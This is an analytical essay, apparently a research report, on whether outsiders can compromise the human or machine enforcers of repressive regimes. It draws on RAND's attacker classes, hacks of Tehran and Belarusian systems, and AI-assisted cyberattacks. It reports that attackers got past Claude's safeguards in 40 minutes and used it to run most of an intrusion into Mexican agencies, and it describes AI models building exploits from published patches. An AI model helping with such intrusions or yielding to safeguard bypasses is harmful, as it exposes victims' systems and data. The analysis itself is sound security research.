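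Travel inside the country also became more expensive. In 2022, a traveller in the border city of Hoeryong needed approval from more police and party officials than before, each of whom reportedly wanted a bribe. New checkpoints lengthened a three-hour lorry journey to seven or eight hours. The research director of Daily NK, a Seoul news outlet with contacts in North Korea, told Human Rights Watch in late 2021 that many traders had stopped travelling because the bribes and delays cost more than they could expect to earn.

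Bribery let people escape some of this regime's repression, and over some 25 years it loosened the government's hold on the border, markets, travel and information. It never threatened to bring the regime down, and it did not make the regime's policies milder. Human Rights Watch finds that repression increased after 2011, while bribes were still part of everyday life. The government evidently cared enough about the control it had lost to spend heavily on regaining it. When it succeeded, most people lost their main sources of income, and food and medicine became scarcer.

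A sufficiently ruthless state can make its human enforcers very expensive to bribe without replacing them with machines. North Korea did so with fences and fear. A former trader whose relative lived near the border said that a soldier who let goods through "would just disappear". The order to shoot was still in force in January 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *North Korea* (2025).

Still, sealing the border took a guard post every 50 to 100 metres along the main fence, and elite troops to watch the guards. Few governments could sustain that. Soldiers also cut corners without being bribed. A former soldier recalled that when his superiors demanded a concrete wall but supplied no cement, his unit put up tree trunks, painted them with watered-down cement and reported the job done. Machines might let a poorer or less terrifying regime seal its border as tightly, although no regime has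 yet shown this.

### Which states have backed rebels

States often pay rebels. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that at least two-thirds of the civil conflicts active since 1975 had received support from other states. The fullest record is the External Support Dataset of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, which covers 1975 to 2017. Meier (2022), in *UCDP External Support Dataset (ESD) Codebook*, defines support as militarily relevant help that an outside party deliberately gives to one side in a war, including troops, weapons, training, intelligence, money and shelter. The dataset leaves out help from diaspora groups, businesses, charities and criminal networks, so it does not cover the donors who fund the NUG or the smugglers who bribe North Korean guards.

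In *Proxy Warfare in Strategic Competition* (2023), Watts, Frederick and colleagues at RAND combined an earlier version of this dataset with three others to cover 1946 to 2010. They found that 136 countries had supported a side in another country's civil war. The United States did so most often, with 50 instances, followed by Russia with 31, Libya with 29 and France with 26. These totals include support for governments as well as rebels.

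Until the Cold War ended, militarily powerful states were more likely than others to back rebels. Afterwards, poorer states were more likely to do so, and weaker evidence suggests that militarily weaker states were too. Pakistan's support for armed groups in India is the standard example, and rival governments in Africa's Great Lakes region also backed rebels against each other. Former colonial powers had backed both rebels and governments during the Cold War, but afterwards they were more likely than other states to support only governments. Watts and colleagues looked only at major powers and at states within 950 kilometres of a war, so their figures can't be used to measure how much being a neighbour matters, and they leave out cases such as Cuba's interventions in Africa. The researchers have systematic data only up to 2010, but note that major powers have since returned to this kind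 of war in Syria, Yemen and Ukraine.

This supports the premise that many weak actors could once turn enforcers or help others do so. A poor state with a grievance could offer a rebel army camps, cash and rifles, and the rebels could then offer government soldiers something better than the government did. If turning a regime's enforcers comes to require the capabilities of a cyber power, most of those 136 countries will lose the means to do it.

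Watts and colleagues conclude that states back rebels mainly to undermine rivals and shift the regional balance of power. SIPRI's review of the research found that outside support often makes wars deadlier and longer, and that attacks on civilians become more common. A neighbour that weakens a repressive regime by backing rebels may leave the people living under it worse off for years, so they would not necessarily lose a protector if that support ended.

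### Sanctions, aid and other outside pressure

The view that little is lost if enforcers can't be bribed depends on outsiders having better tools. In *Foreign Pressure and the Politics of Autocratic Survival* (2015), Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright tested five, using data on dictatorships since 1946: aid with political conditions, economic sanctions, "naming and shaming" over human rights, prosecutions for abuses, and military intervention.

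The results of foreign pressure depend on how a ruler stays in power, and Budra (2016), in *Book Review*, summarises them by type of regime. Conditions on aid work best against regimes run by a ruling party, such as China after Mao, because they reduce the money available to keep supporters loyal. Sanctions work best against personalist regimes, in which one man rules by handing out favours, as Muammar Gaddafi did in Libya. Public shaming works best against military regimes, which have often replaced a democracy and govern people who remember living in one. The threat of prosecution can backfire, since a dictator who has already chosen repression and expects to stand trial has a strong reason to keep fighting. Military interventions have seldom produced a democracy.

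All these effects are limited. The prize committee called the book's findings sombre in ECPR's *Laudatio Rokkan Prize 2017* (2017). Foreign pressure tends to destabilise a dictatorship only under narrow conditions and may even entrench it. When a regime falls, another dictatorship often replaces it. This is most likely after personalist rule, which is the type of dictatorship most exposed to sanctions and is fast becoming the most common.

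Sanctions can also make repression worse. A personalist ruler who can no longer afford favours has to rely more on force, as Budra notes. Party and military regimes instead raise more tax at home and spend more on both buying support and repressing opponents, according to *Dealing with Tyranny*, an earlier article by Escribà-Folch and Wright on sanctions between 1960 and 1997. Banque de France (2026) has since confirmed that single-party regimes withstand sanctions well.

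The United Nations sanctions on North Korea in 2016 and 2017 fit this pattern. They targeted 90% of the country's official exports, but Human Rights Watch saw no sign that the damage had changed the government's conduct. China's enforcement also disrupted the informal trade in food and medicine, which the sanctions did not cover. Pressure from the world's most powerful states had helped close a cheap trade route that ordinary people were using.

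### How much there is to lose

The sceptics are right that bribes or salaries alone did not bring down a regime in any of the three cases. Soldiers changed sides in large groups only when they were losing a war. There is also no sign that turning enforcers cheaply persuaded a government to repress less. There is better evidence that it weakened governments. Myanmar's army lost battalions and camps, and North Korea's rulers lost some of their control over the border and the economy for a generation.

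But the tools that sceptics would rely on instead also have a poor record. Sanctions and conditional aid rarely unseat a dictator, and foreign military intervention rarely produces a democracy. If outsiders could no longer turn enforcers, they would have few effective tools left.

Some of these tools would probably also work less well against machines. A personalist ruler whose machine enforcers needed no pay could still use force after the money for favours ran out. Automation would therefore protect the type of regime that sanctions have been most effective at destabilising. This is an inference, since every regime in these studies depended on human enforcers.

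Those who think little is lost also measure the loss by its effect on governments. The 2,706 North Koreans who reached the South in 2011 did not visibly weaken the regime. But if the river had been guarded by machines that nobody could bribe or slip past, most of those people would have stayed in North Korea.

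## What it takes to compromise a protected system, and who has done it

Whether anyone could turn a machine guarding the North Korean river would depend on how well its owner had protected it and on who was trying. RAND (2024) gave rough estimates of both in a study of how AI companies could stop thieves from copying model weights, the trained parameters that hold what an AI model has learned. The study drew on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attacking operations into five classes by operational capacity (OC) and described the protection needed against each.

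### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
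| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The classes describe operations, so one agency can appear in more than one row. RAND thinks the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Teams in the upper classes also have advantages that money alone doesn't buy. An OC4 team has legal cover from its government and can intercept traffic on communications networks. An OC5 team also has expertise years ahead of anything public and infrastructure its state has built over decades.

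Each of the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) is meant to defeat the class of attacker with the same number. At SL1 an organisation uses ordinary commercial security products and sensible passwords, and at SL2 it applies the industry's best practice everywhere. A hardened system, one that defeats ordinary criminals and hobbyists, is therefore at about SL2. Costs rise steeply after that. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence and tight limits on what insiders can do. SL4 requires four layers, with the critical protections built into hardware because the defender can no longer trust software. SL5 requires eight layers and a network completely cut off from the outside world.

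RAND is less confident that systems at the higher security levels will stop the attackers they are meant to stop. It expects an SL1 system to stop amateurs, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The experts also rated, on a five-point scale, how feasible 38 attack routes were for each class. The routes ranged from stolen passwords and software flaws to armed break-ins. Eight were likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A state agency therefore has options that nobody else has, which supports the argument that leverage moves up, but the other 30 routes are not exclusive to state agencies.

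For these ratings, the experts imagined an average technology company at SL1, so a route that a criminal gang could use there might fail against a guarded military network. They also counted a route as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. But each rating covers a single operation, so the scores understate the chances of a group that keeps trying.

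RAND still uses the framework. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five classes to the theft of research know-how and lists 44 routes. Its experts thought even an OC1 amateur could use several of them, mainly because defenders leave passwords exposed or set up their systems wrongly. These mistakes are easy to correct, and the study found that measures at the two lowest levels put little burden on an organisation, so a regime with a competent IT department could eventually shut out its least capable opponents.

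The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed deeply about whether any system can withstand the strongest states. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, a regime could keep outside hackers out at a price a large company can afford, but if the second is right, a great power can always get in.

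### Four outsiders and one drone fleet

Suppose a regime patrols its border with drones, and four outsiders want to take control of them. A smuggling ring can hire one good hacker for $10,000. A rebel government has ten paid professionals and a budget of $1 million, a neighbour's intelligence service has 100 specialists and $10 million, and a great power will spend up to $1 billion.

| Outsider | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
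|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling ring (OC2) | Able | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Rebel government (OC3) | Able | Able | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Neighbour's intelligence service (OC4) | Able | Able | Able | Stopped | Stopped |
| Great power (OC5) | Able | Able | Able | Able | Not reliably able |

"Able" means that the protection was not designed to stop an operation of that size, and "stopped" means that it probably would stop one. The smugglers are stopped as soon as the drones are hardened, and the rebels are stopped one level higher. At SL3 only states are still able to compromise the system, which is the situation described in the argument that leverage moves up.

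Money does not explain why the rebels drop out at OC4. The OC4 budget is only ten times the OC3 budget, while the OC3 budget is a hundred times the OC2 budget. On paper, Myanmar's National Unity Government could have paid for an OC4 operation with the rewards it listed for 20 aircraft. It would still have lacked the 100 specialists, legal cover and access to communications networks. A friendly state could provide those, but that state would then decide which drones to attack and when.

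SL4 leaves fewer likely attackers than the table suggests, because only an OC5 operation is likely to succeed against it and even the strongest states run very few of those. A regime at SL4 would have to worry about a great power only if the regime were among that power's most important targets. Iran clearly ranks that high for Israel. A small dictatorship with no nuclear programme and no oil may not rank that high for anyone, in which case its opponents would have nobody to ask for help.

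No outsider reliably succeeds against a system at SL5. This supports the view that outsiders would keep no leverage, but only if the machines in the field are protected as well as the data centre, and SL5 is harder to meet in the field. RAND's design keeps the model on an isolated network and puts security ahead of keeping the service running, whereas a patrol drone has to receive orders by radio and a street camera hangs from a pole that anyone can reach. An attacker would start with these machines, which a regime might leave well below SL5 even if its data centre came close to it.

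### Where the scale fits badly

RAND built its scale around the theft of valuable files from companies, and taking over a drone may not involve stealing anything. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice. An order to land is a very short message, so limits on how much data can leave a system wouldn't stop it. But taking over a machine may be harder than stealing data from it in other ways, since the intruder has to understand how it works and keep control while its owner fights back. RAND left sabotage and tampering out of its study, so its ratings can't show whether taking over a drone is easier or harder overall than stealing files.

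The budgets are thresholds between classes, not the price of breaking into a particular system. Depending on luck, a team might break into an SL3 system for much less than $10 million, or spend the full amount and fail. The ratings also reflect what was feasible in 2024, and AI may have changed some of the costs since then.

States pay less for each attack than the totals imply because they reuse tools. RAND gives $500,000 as an illustrative cost of finding or buying one serious flaw in the Chrome browser. An agency that already has such a zero-day, a flaw the maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed, can use it against many targets for little extra. Each use risks exposing the flaw, but the agency can spread the original cost over dozens of operations, while a rebel group with one enemy has to pay the full price for one result.

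A country doesn't have to be rich to build up such a stock. North Korea's government pays many of its officials little or nothing, yet RAND cites an allegation that it puts 10% to 20% of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million, into cyber operations.

The analysis also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that a company's models are much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services are willing to use state power against it at home. If a regime imports its machines, the government of the country where the vendor is based may therefore have the easiest way in.

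### The Tehran cameras

As protests kept returning, the Iranian government put up tens of thousands of cameras across Tehran. In the metro, the authorities use facial recognition cameras to identify women who do not wear the compulsory headscarf. These cameras are limited machine enforcers, since people make the arrests.

On 28 February 2026 Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, in an air strike on his compound in Tehran, at the start of a joint attack with the United States. The Financial Times soon reported, in an account reprinted as The News International's *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), that hacked traffic cameras had helped. Israel reportedly had access to nearly all of the city's traffic cameras for years and had their encrypted images sent to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel.

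One camera happened to show where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars. Israeli analysts used software to build a file on each guard, with his address, his working hours, his route to work and the official he usually protected. Watching the guards let them follow the routine of a compound they couldn't see into.

On the morning of the strike, hacked cameras and phone networks indicated that Khamenei's meeting was going ahead and that senior officials were on their way. Israel reportedly controlled almost every traffic camera in the city, but the cameras were one of hundreds of streams of intelligence, and the firmest confirmation came from a human source the Americans had. Israel also interfered with about a dozen mobile phone towers nearby, so that anyone calling to warn the guards would hear a busy line.

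The break-in was also a small part of the effort. A CNN report carried by ABC15 describes a system that Israel built over the past decade to turn camera images, intercepted calls, satellite pictures and reports from agents into map coordinates for a strike. Technologists, data analysts and engineers checked its recommendations. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the wider apparatus for killing Iran's leaders took decades to build. Nobody has published a budget, but the staff, the time and the inherited infrastructure look like OC5. A smaller group without these resources could not have used the same camera feeds to target a strike.

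Almost everything known about the cameras' part in the killing comes from anonymous sources. The Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter. The Associated Press, in an investigation that SecurityWeek published as *Iran Built a Vast Camera Network to Control Dissent*, relied on an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation, and CNN relied on Israeli officials and sources. Some of these may be the same people, so the three reports can't be counted as independent confirmations. Israel would also benefit if Iranian officials stopped trusting their own equipment. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the Associated Press, and the CIA declined to comment to the Financial Times.

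On-the-record statements only partly support the story. The top US officer, General Dan Caine, said American intelligence had enabled the Israeli strike but gave no details. Vetogate's *وزير الخارجية الإيراني يعترف* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, acknowledged in July that a major security breach was behind the attack and said the breach might be continuing. He said high-level meetings may have been spied on, but that could have been done in many ways.

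The best evidence about the cameras predates the strike. In September 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said publicly that "all the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel". Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary had also described Israel using them that June to find and bomb a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Israel therefore probably had long-standing access to many of Tehran's cameras. The evidence is weaker that it had access to nearly all of them, and that they made a real difference on 28 February.

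It is also unclear how well Iran had protected the cameras. Matt Brown, a security researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, suspects that they were on a private network unreachable from the internet. Getting into such a network is "the hard part", he says. The rest is easier because the designers of closed networks often assume that no intruder will get in, and so don't put passwords on the cameras. A state can prepare by buying the same models and paying researchers to look for unknown flaws. A disloyal insider can also give attackers access to a closed network.

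If Brown is right, Tehran's cameras had one strong barrier with little behind it, short of the two independent layers RAND asks for at SL3. Sanctions also make it hard for Iran to get up-to-date hardware and software, and pirated copies of Windows are common there. Iran had years of warnings and still didn't shut the intruders out. A richer government might have done better, though many repressive governments aren't rich.

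Cameras connected directly to the internet are far easier to get into. The security engineer Paul Marrapese told the Associated Press that a scan in 2026 had found nearly three million unprotected feeds worldwide, including almost 2,000 in Iran. According to Israeli media, Hamas hacked cameras in southern Israel before its attack of 7 October 2023 and used them to watch army patrols. Walla's *מאות מצלמות נפרצו בישראל* (2026) reports that intruders suspected of working for Iran got into more than 250 security cameras in Israel within a year. One camera, in a chicken coop in the north, showed the movements of security forces.

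Fear of such attacks may be enough to make a regime give up some of its surveillance. Citing informed sources, Srivastava and Miller (2026) report in *الذكاء الاصطناعي.. مخاوف استغلال كاميرات المراقبة المرورية للتجسس* that Russian security services had to shut down parts of a surveillance system. Such fear resembles the distrust that Myanmar's rebels hoped their price list would spread among the army's commanders.

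Israel's access changed little for Iranians under surveillance. The police kept using the cameras while Israel also received the images. In January 2026, by which time Israel had reportedly had access for years, the regime crushed nationwide protests and killed many thousands of people.

### An exile group and fifteen volunteers

The public record probably makes weak groups look more important than they are, because intelligence agencies hide their successes while activists announce theirs and sometimes exaggerate them. Even so, two such groups got further into the systems of repressive states than one would expect from the budgets in RAND's table.

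The first is the Mujahedeen-e-Khalq (MEK), an Iranian exile group based largely in Albania. On 2 June 2022 it claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran, along with the city government's websites. The Times of Israel's *Iranian dissident group says it hacked 5,000 surveillance cameras in Tehran* reports that an affiliate of Iranian state television acknowledged a disruption to the cameras, and that a semi-official news agency quoted the municipality as admitting the hack. SecurityWeek reports that Agence France-Presse could not verify the group's claim.

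The attackers released gigabytes of footage and internal data and put cameras and about 150 websites and online services out of action. Five days later, most of the services were still down and the city had told its employees not to switch on their computers, according to Iran International's *Tehran’s City Council Accuses Mossad, MEK For Last Week’s Cyberattack* (2022). The MEK said the cameras had been used to identify and detain protesters, so even a short outage had some value to people on the streets. There is no sign that the group made the cameras do anything new.

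If the claim is true, an exile group, the MEK, had also got into Tehran's cameras, so Israel's access to them is poor evidence that only a cyber power can turn such a system. The MEK gave itself away on the day it struck, while Israel had the patience to stay hidden for years. Israel also had the software to make sense of the images and aircraft to act on them.

The chairman of Tehran's city council blamed the attack on Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, working with the MEK. He may have been right, in which case the attack counts as the work of a state. But he also had a reason to prefer that explanation, because an attack involving Mossad was less embarrassing than one by exiles alone.

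The Cyber Partisans of Belarus are a better test, because more is known about their members. The group formed in September 2020, after a disputed election that kept Alexander Lukashenko in power and a violent crackdown on the protests that followed. A spokesman told Gallagher, in *The hackers trying to overthrow Belarusian leader Lukashenko*, that the group had about 15 members. Only three or four of them did the hacking, and most worked in the IT industry. That puts the group between OC2 and OC3.

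In the summer of 2021, Belarusian hackers took data from dozens of police and interior ministry databases, including lists of alleged informers, footage from police drones, and between one and two million minutes of secretly recorded phone calls. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Belarusian journalists confirmed the stolen passport database was genuine. Lukashenko indirectly admitted the loss of sensitive data that August, according to DW's *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime* (2021). The head of his security service blamed foreign agencies.

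The databases were among the state's most secret, but the defences around them can't have been very strong if such a small group got through. The hackers also had help that RAND's budgets don't include. An affiliate had earlier got inside a government building and into its network, and the group worked with Bypol, an organisation of police officers who had left the force in protest. A regime that needed fewer police officers would produce fewer defectors who could help outsiders break into its machines.

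The stolen files also gave activists leverage over human enforcers. They published the names and addresses of officials and alleged informers, and an adviser to the exiled opposition said that this caused fractures within the government and a feeling that nobody could be trusted. It did not bring down the government, which was the group's stated aim. Donations later allowed some members to hack full-time, according to The Record's *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war*, and in 2024 the group was still threatening worse attacks if the repression continued.

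### From reading a system to commanding it

In both Tehran and Minsk, the strongest evidence is for the theft of data. Hackers have stopped systems less often, and the evidence that they have commanded one is weaker still. The Cyber Partisans told Gallagher they had sabotaged more than 240 surveillance cameras. CEPA reports a larger claim, that they had got into every speed and surveillance camera in the country and suspended over 125,000 fines. Suspending fines would mean making an enforcement system act against its owner's wishes, but the only evidence that they did so is their own word.

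Reports of their attacks on the Belarusian railway became more dramatic over time. According to Courthouse News, in January 2022 the group encrypted much of the railway's data and said it had entered the signalling and control system but left it alone for safety reasons. After Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, partly through Belarus, a breach of the traffic control system disrupted trains around a junction between Minsk and Orsha. A source quoted by Fortune (2022) said the system was soon working again. By 2024 an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek said the hackers had hijacked the railway's signals and paralysed the transit of Russian military equipment. The earlier accounts support a disruption, which counts as disabling in this terminology, but they don't show hackers directing trains.

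Even a strong state may find it easier to stop military machines than to take them over. Israel disabled Iran's air defences in June 2025 by combining cyber attacks with short-range drones and precision weapons that destroyed the radars. The News International's account also gives one of the few public prices for turning an enemy's equipment against it. Israel became a supplier to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, and sold it thousands of pagers and radios with explosives hidden inside. The operation took several years and cost $300 million, 30 times the OC4 budget.

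The clearest demonstration of command over a robot took far fewer resources, and nobody used it against a government. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in several four-legged and humanoid robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, and the researchers warned that the compromised robot could then infect others nearby. The researchers wanted the flaws fixed and were testing commercial products with weak protection, so their findings are limited evidence about a guarded military fleet. But a police force that buys robots off the shelf gets the same flaws as the manufacturer's other customers.

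## Whether AI puts such attacks within reach of weak groups

RAND's more capable classes of attacker differ from the less capable ones mainly in the specialists they have, and AI can now do some of those specialists' work. If a rebel group can rent or download such an AI for a few thousand dollars, weak groups may regain some of the leverage that has shifted to strong states.

### What $100,000 bought in 2026

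The most striking public result concerns digital signatures, which let a computer check mathematically who sent a message. A drone can use them to confirm that an order or a software update comes from its owner. Anyone who could forge the owner's signature could get the drone to accept false orders and updates.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's AI models, worked with one researcher to find a better attack on it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack halved HAWK's effective key size, so users would need keys twice as long for the security they had expected. For the smallest version, the expected effort of recovering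 a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The work cost a fifth of what Myanmar's National Unity Government offered for one aircraft. At that price and with that level of expertise, a rebel government could carry out research that once needed a team of rare experts.

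But no rebel government could have bought it, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Nobody was using HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it. Wetmore (2026) argues in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the evaluation process worked as it should. The same model also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, but only on a weakened version with seven of its ten rounds, and even that attack is far from practical. A regime that uses well-tested ciphers has little to fear from these results, but more to fear from mistakes in the software around the ciphers. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview had already found such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries.

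### Governments and companies breached with AI

Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody used commercial AI models to help break into Mexican government bodies. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the attacker's records online, including long conversations with Claude. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, the breach reached nine agencies. The stolen data included tax records for 195 million identities and 15.5 million vehicle registrations with names, addresses and number plates. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the first figure presumably includes companies, dead people or duplicates.

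The files would be useful against enforcers, even though none of these agencies is one. Israeli analysts learned the routines of Iranian bodyguards partly from where the guards parked. An insurgent with a national vehicle register could look up the names and addresses of the owners of cars parked outside a police station.

Claude generated and carried out about 75% of the remote activity, by Gambit's count. The attackers typed just over 1,000 requests, which led to more than 5,000 commands on government networks. They used an OpenAI model to sort through data from 305 servers. Claude questioned or refused some requests, but the attackers got past its safeguards in 40 minutes. OpenAI, however, said its own tools had refused the attempts to break its rules.

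The number of people involved is uncertain. Live Science describes a small group, while Check Point Research (2026) attributes the campaign to a single operator. Either way, that is far fewer than the 100 specialists in an OC4 operation. Gambit did not think a foreign government was behind the campaign.

Some of the victims dispute the story. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach and that the state of Jalisco denied its systems were affected. Gambit also had a commercial interest in a dramatic case, since it published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. One part of the campaign, the intrusion at the water utility serving Monterrey, is better supported. Dragos, an industrial security firm, examined more than 350 of the attacker's files and found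 that the utility's office network had been significantly compromised.

The closest the attacker came in this case to taking over a machine was at the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude recognised a route from the office network towards the equipment that controls the water system, although the attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of such equipment. Claude's attempt to log in failed, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker ever reached the controls. As in Tehran and Minsk, the intruder obtained data without gaining command. Dragos concluded that AI had made the attack faster, cutting tool-building from days or weeks to hours, but had added no new techniques.

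Later cases in 2026 support the same conclusion. Ticong's *Hackers Steal 8.2M Records From 90 South Korean Organizations* (2026) reports that South Korean police uncovered an operation that took 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations, with AI speeding up dozens of the breaches. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that a security researcher watched a Chinese-speaking hacker use AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies over a couple of weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) estimates the cost at about $5,000, half the budget of RAND's lone professional.

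So AI has already made weak attackers more productive. But most of these victims were probably poorly protected, and Dragos says organisations without basic security are at the greatest risk. No lone attacker is yet publicly known to have used AI to take over a guarded fleet of drones. The most capable attackers may be missing from the public record, since Gambit found this attacker only because the evidence was left in the open.

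### Who can use the strongest models

Anthropic sells its leading model to the public as Fable 5. It describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The company's own staff and the people it approves are therefore best placed to find flaws.

The US government has shown that it can overrule both. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control order over national security risks, and Anthropic abruptly switched off both models for all users. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would misuse such systems. *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that two weeks later the government let more than 100 companies and institutions use Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its own new model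 to a few vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities. *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the White House had cleared both Anthropic models by 1 July.

This episode supports the view that leverage moves up to the great powers. A great power can keep the best attacking tool from rebels and also the best defensive tool from a regime. A ruler who relied on an American model to check his drones' software could have lost that protection overnight.

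Outsiders do get into restricted AI systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* reports that about 200 organisations in 15 countries had access to Mythos in June 2026, and that unauthorised users had already got in once. Each new organisation adds employees whom an outsider could bribe.

A simpler option for weak groups is to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No company can monitor their use or cut them off, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the models' safeguards barely hindered its tests. The models are also cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and $85 with the closed models used for comparison.

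Estimates of how far behind these models are vary with the test:

| Who measured | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, got a result close to AISI's when it rated the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as similar to those of a Claude model from February.

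Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes from such progress that limits on access can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users. That is probably right over a year or two, but a six-month lead is still very useful to an intelligence agency with a list of targets. AISI also warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. GLM-5.2 did worse on long operations than on short tasks. On an undefended simulated network, it stalled about a third of the way through a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours.

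Rebels also can't count on a steady supply of new open models, because the leading ones in these tests came from a few Chinese companies. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that one of them, Z.ai, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. A two-week delay changes little, but if such companies stopped publishing their best models, or Beijing told them to stop, rebels elsewhere would fall further behind every month.

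### A race between catching up and patching

Suppose that in January a leading model becomes able to find a flaw that gives an attacker control of a certain make of drone and camera. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that an open-weight model could find the same flaw about six months later, in July. Suppose also that one regime repairs its drones within two months, a second takes nine months to repair its cameras, and a third never does.

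| Who is looking | Drones patched after 2 months | Cameras patched after 9 months | Cameras never patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyber power with a leading model | Open from January to March | Open from January to October | Open from January onwards |
| A rebel group with an open-weight model | Never open | Open from July to October | Open from July onwards |

A weak group can exploit a flaw only if the owner takes longer to repair it than open-weight models take to catch up, and the difference is the time the group has to act. If the lag were four months instead of six, the rebels would have five months instead of three to exploit the second regime's cameras, but they would still have no time to exploit the drones. A regime that took five months to patch would be safe from them with a six-month lag but exposed for one month with a four-month lag.

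In practice the rebels may not have to wait until July, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that, for six releases of the Firefox browser, GLM-5.3 had turned the fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. If the drone maker releases its fix in February and the fleet finishes installing it in March, the rebels have a month to build and use an attack, and need very little money. But they also need to see the fix. Firefox publishes its code, while a military supplier can send updates privately, so a regime is more exposed if it buys the same drones as farmers and film crews.

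Closed models are faster still. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the fixes for 21 flaws in the core of Windows, and it built eight attacks that turned limited access to a computer into full control. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the slowest of the eight took 5.7 hours, and the model could crash the machine with 18 of the 21 flaws. This is a rare measurement of the gap between disabling a machine and turning it, and the model could disable the machine more than twice as often as it could turn it.

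The example also assumes that somebody tells the regime about the flaw in January. A cyber power that found it first might keep it secret, and then the two-month period would never start. The flaw would stay unpatched until July, when the rebels and the regime's own engineers could both find it with the same free model. A regime that searches its own code regularly might find it before the rebels do, especially if only the regime has the source code. But a regime that bought its drones abroad may not have the source code either.

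### Finding flaws before the attackers do

Defenders are using the strongest models to find software flaws on a large scale. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's limited-access programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in twelve days, a job the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. A vendor that uses the models this way before releasing a product can remove a flaw before any attacker has a copy to study.

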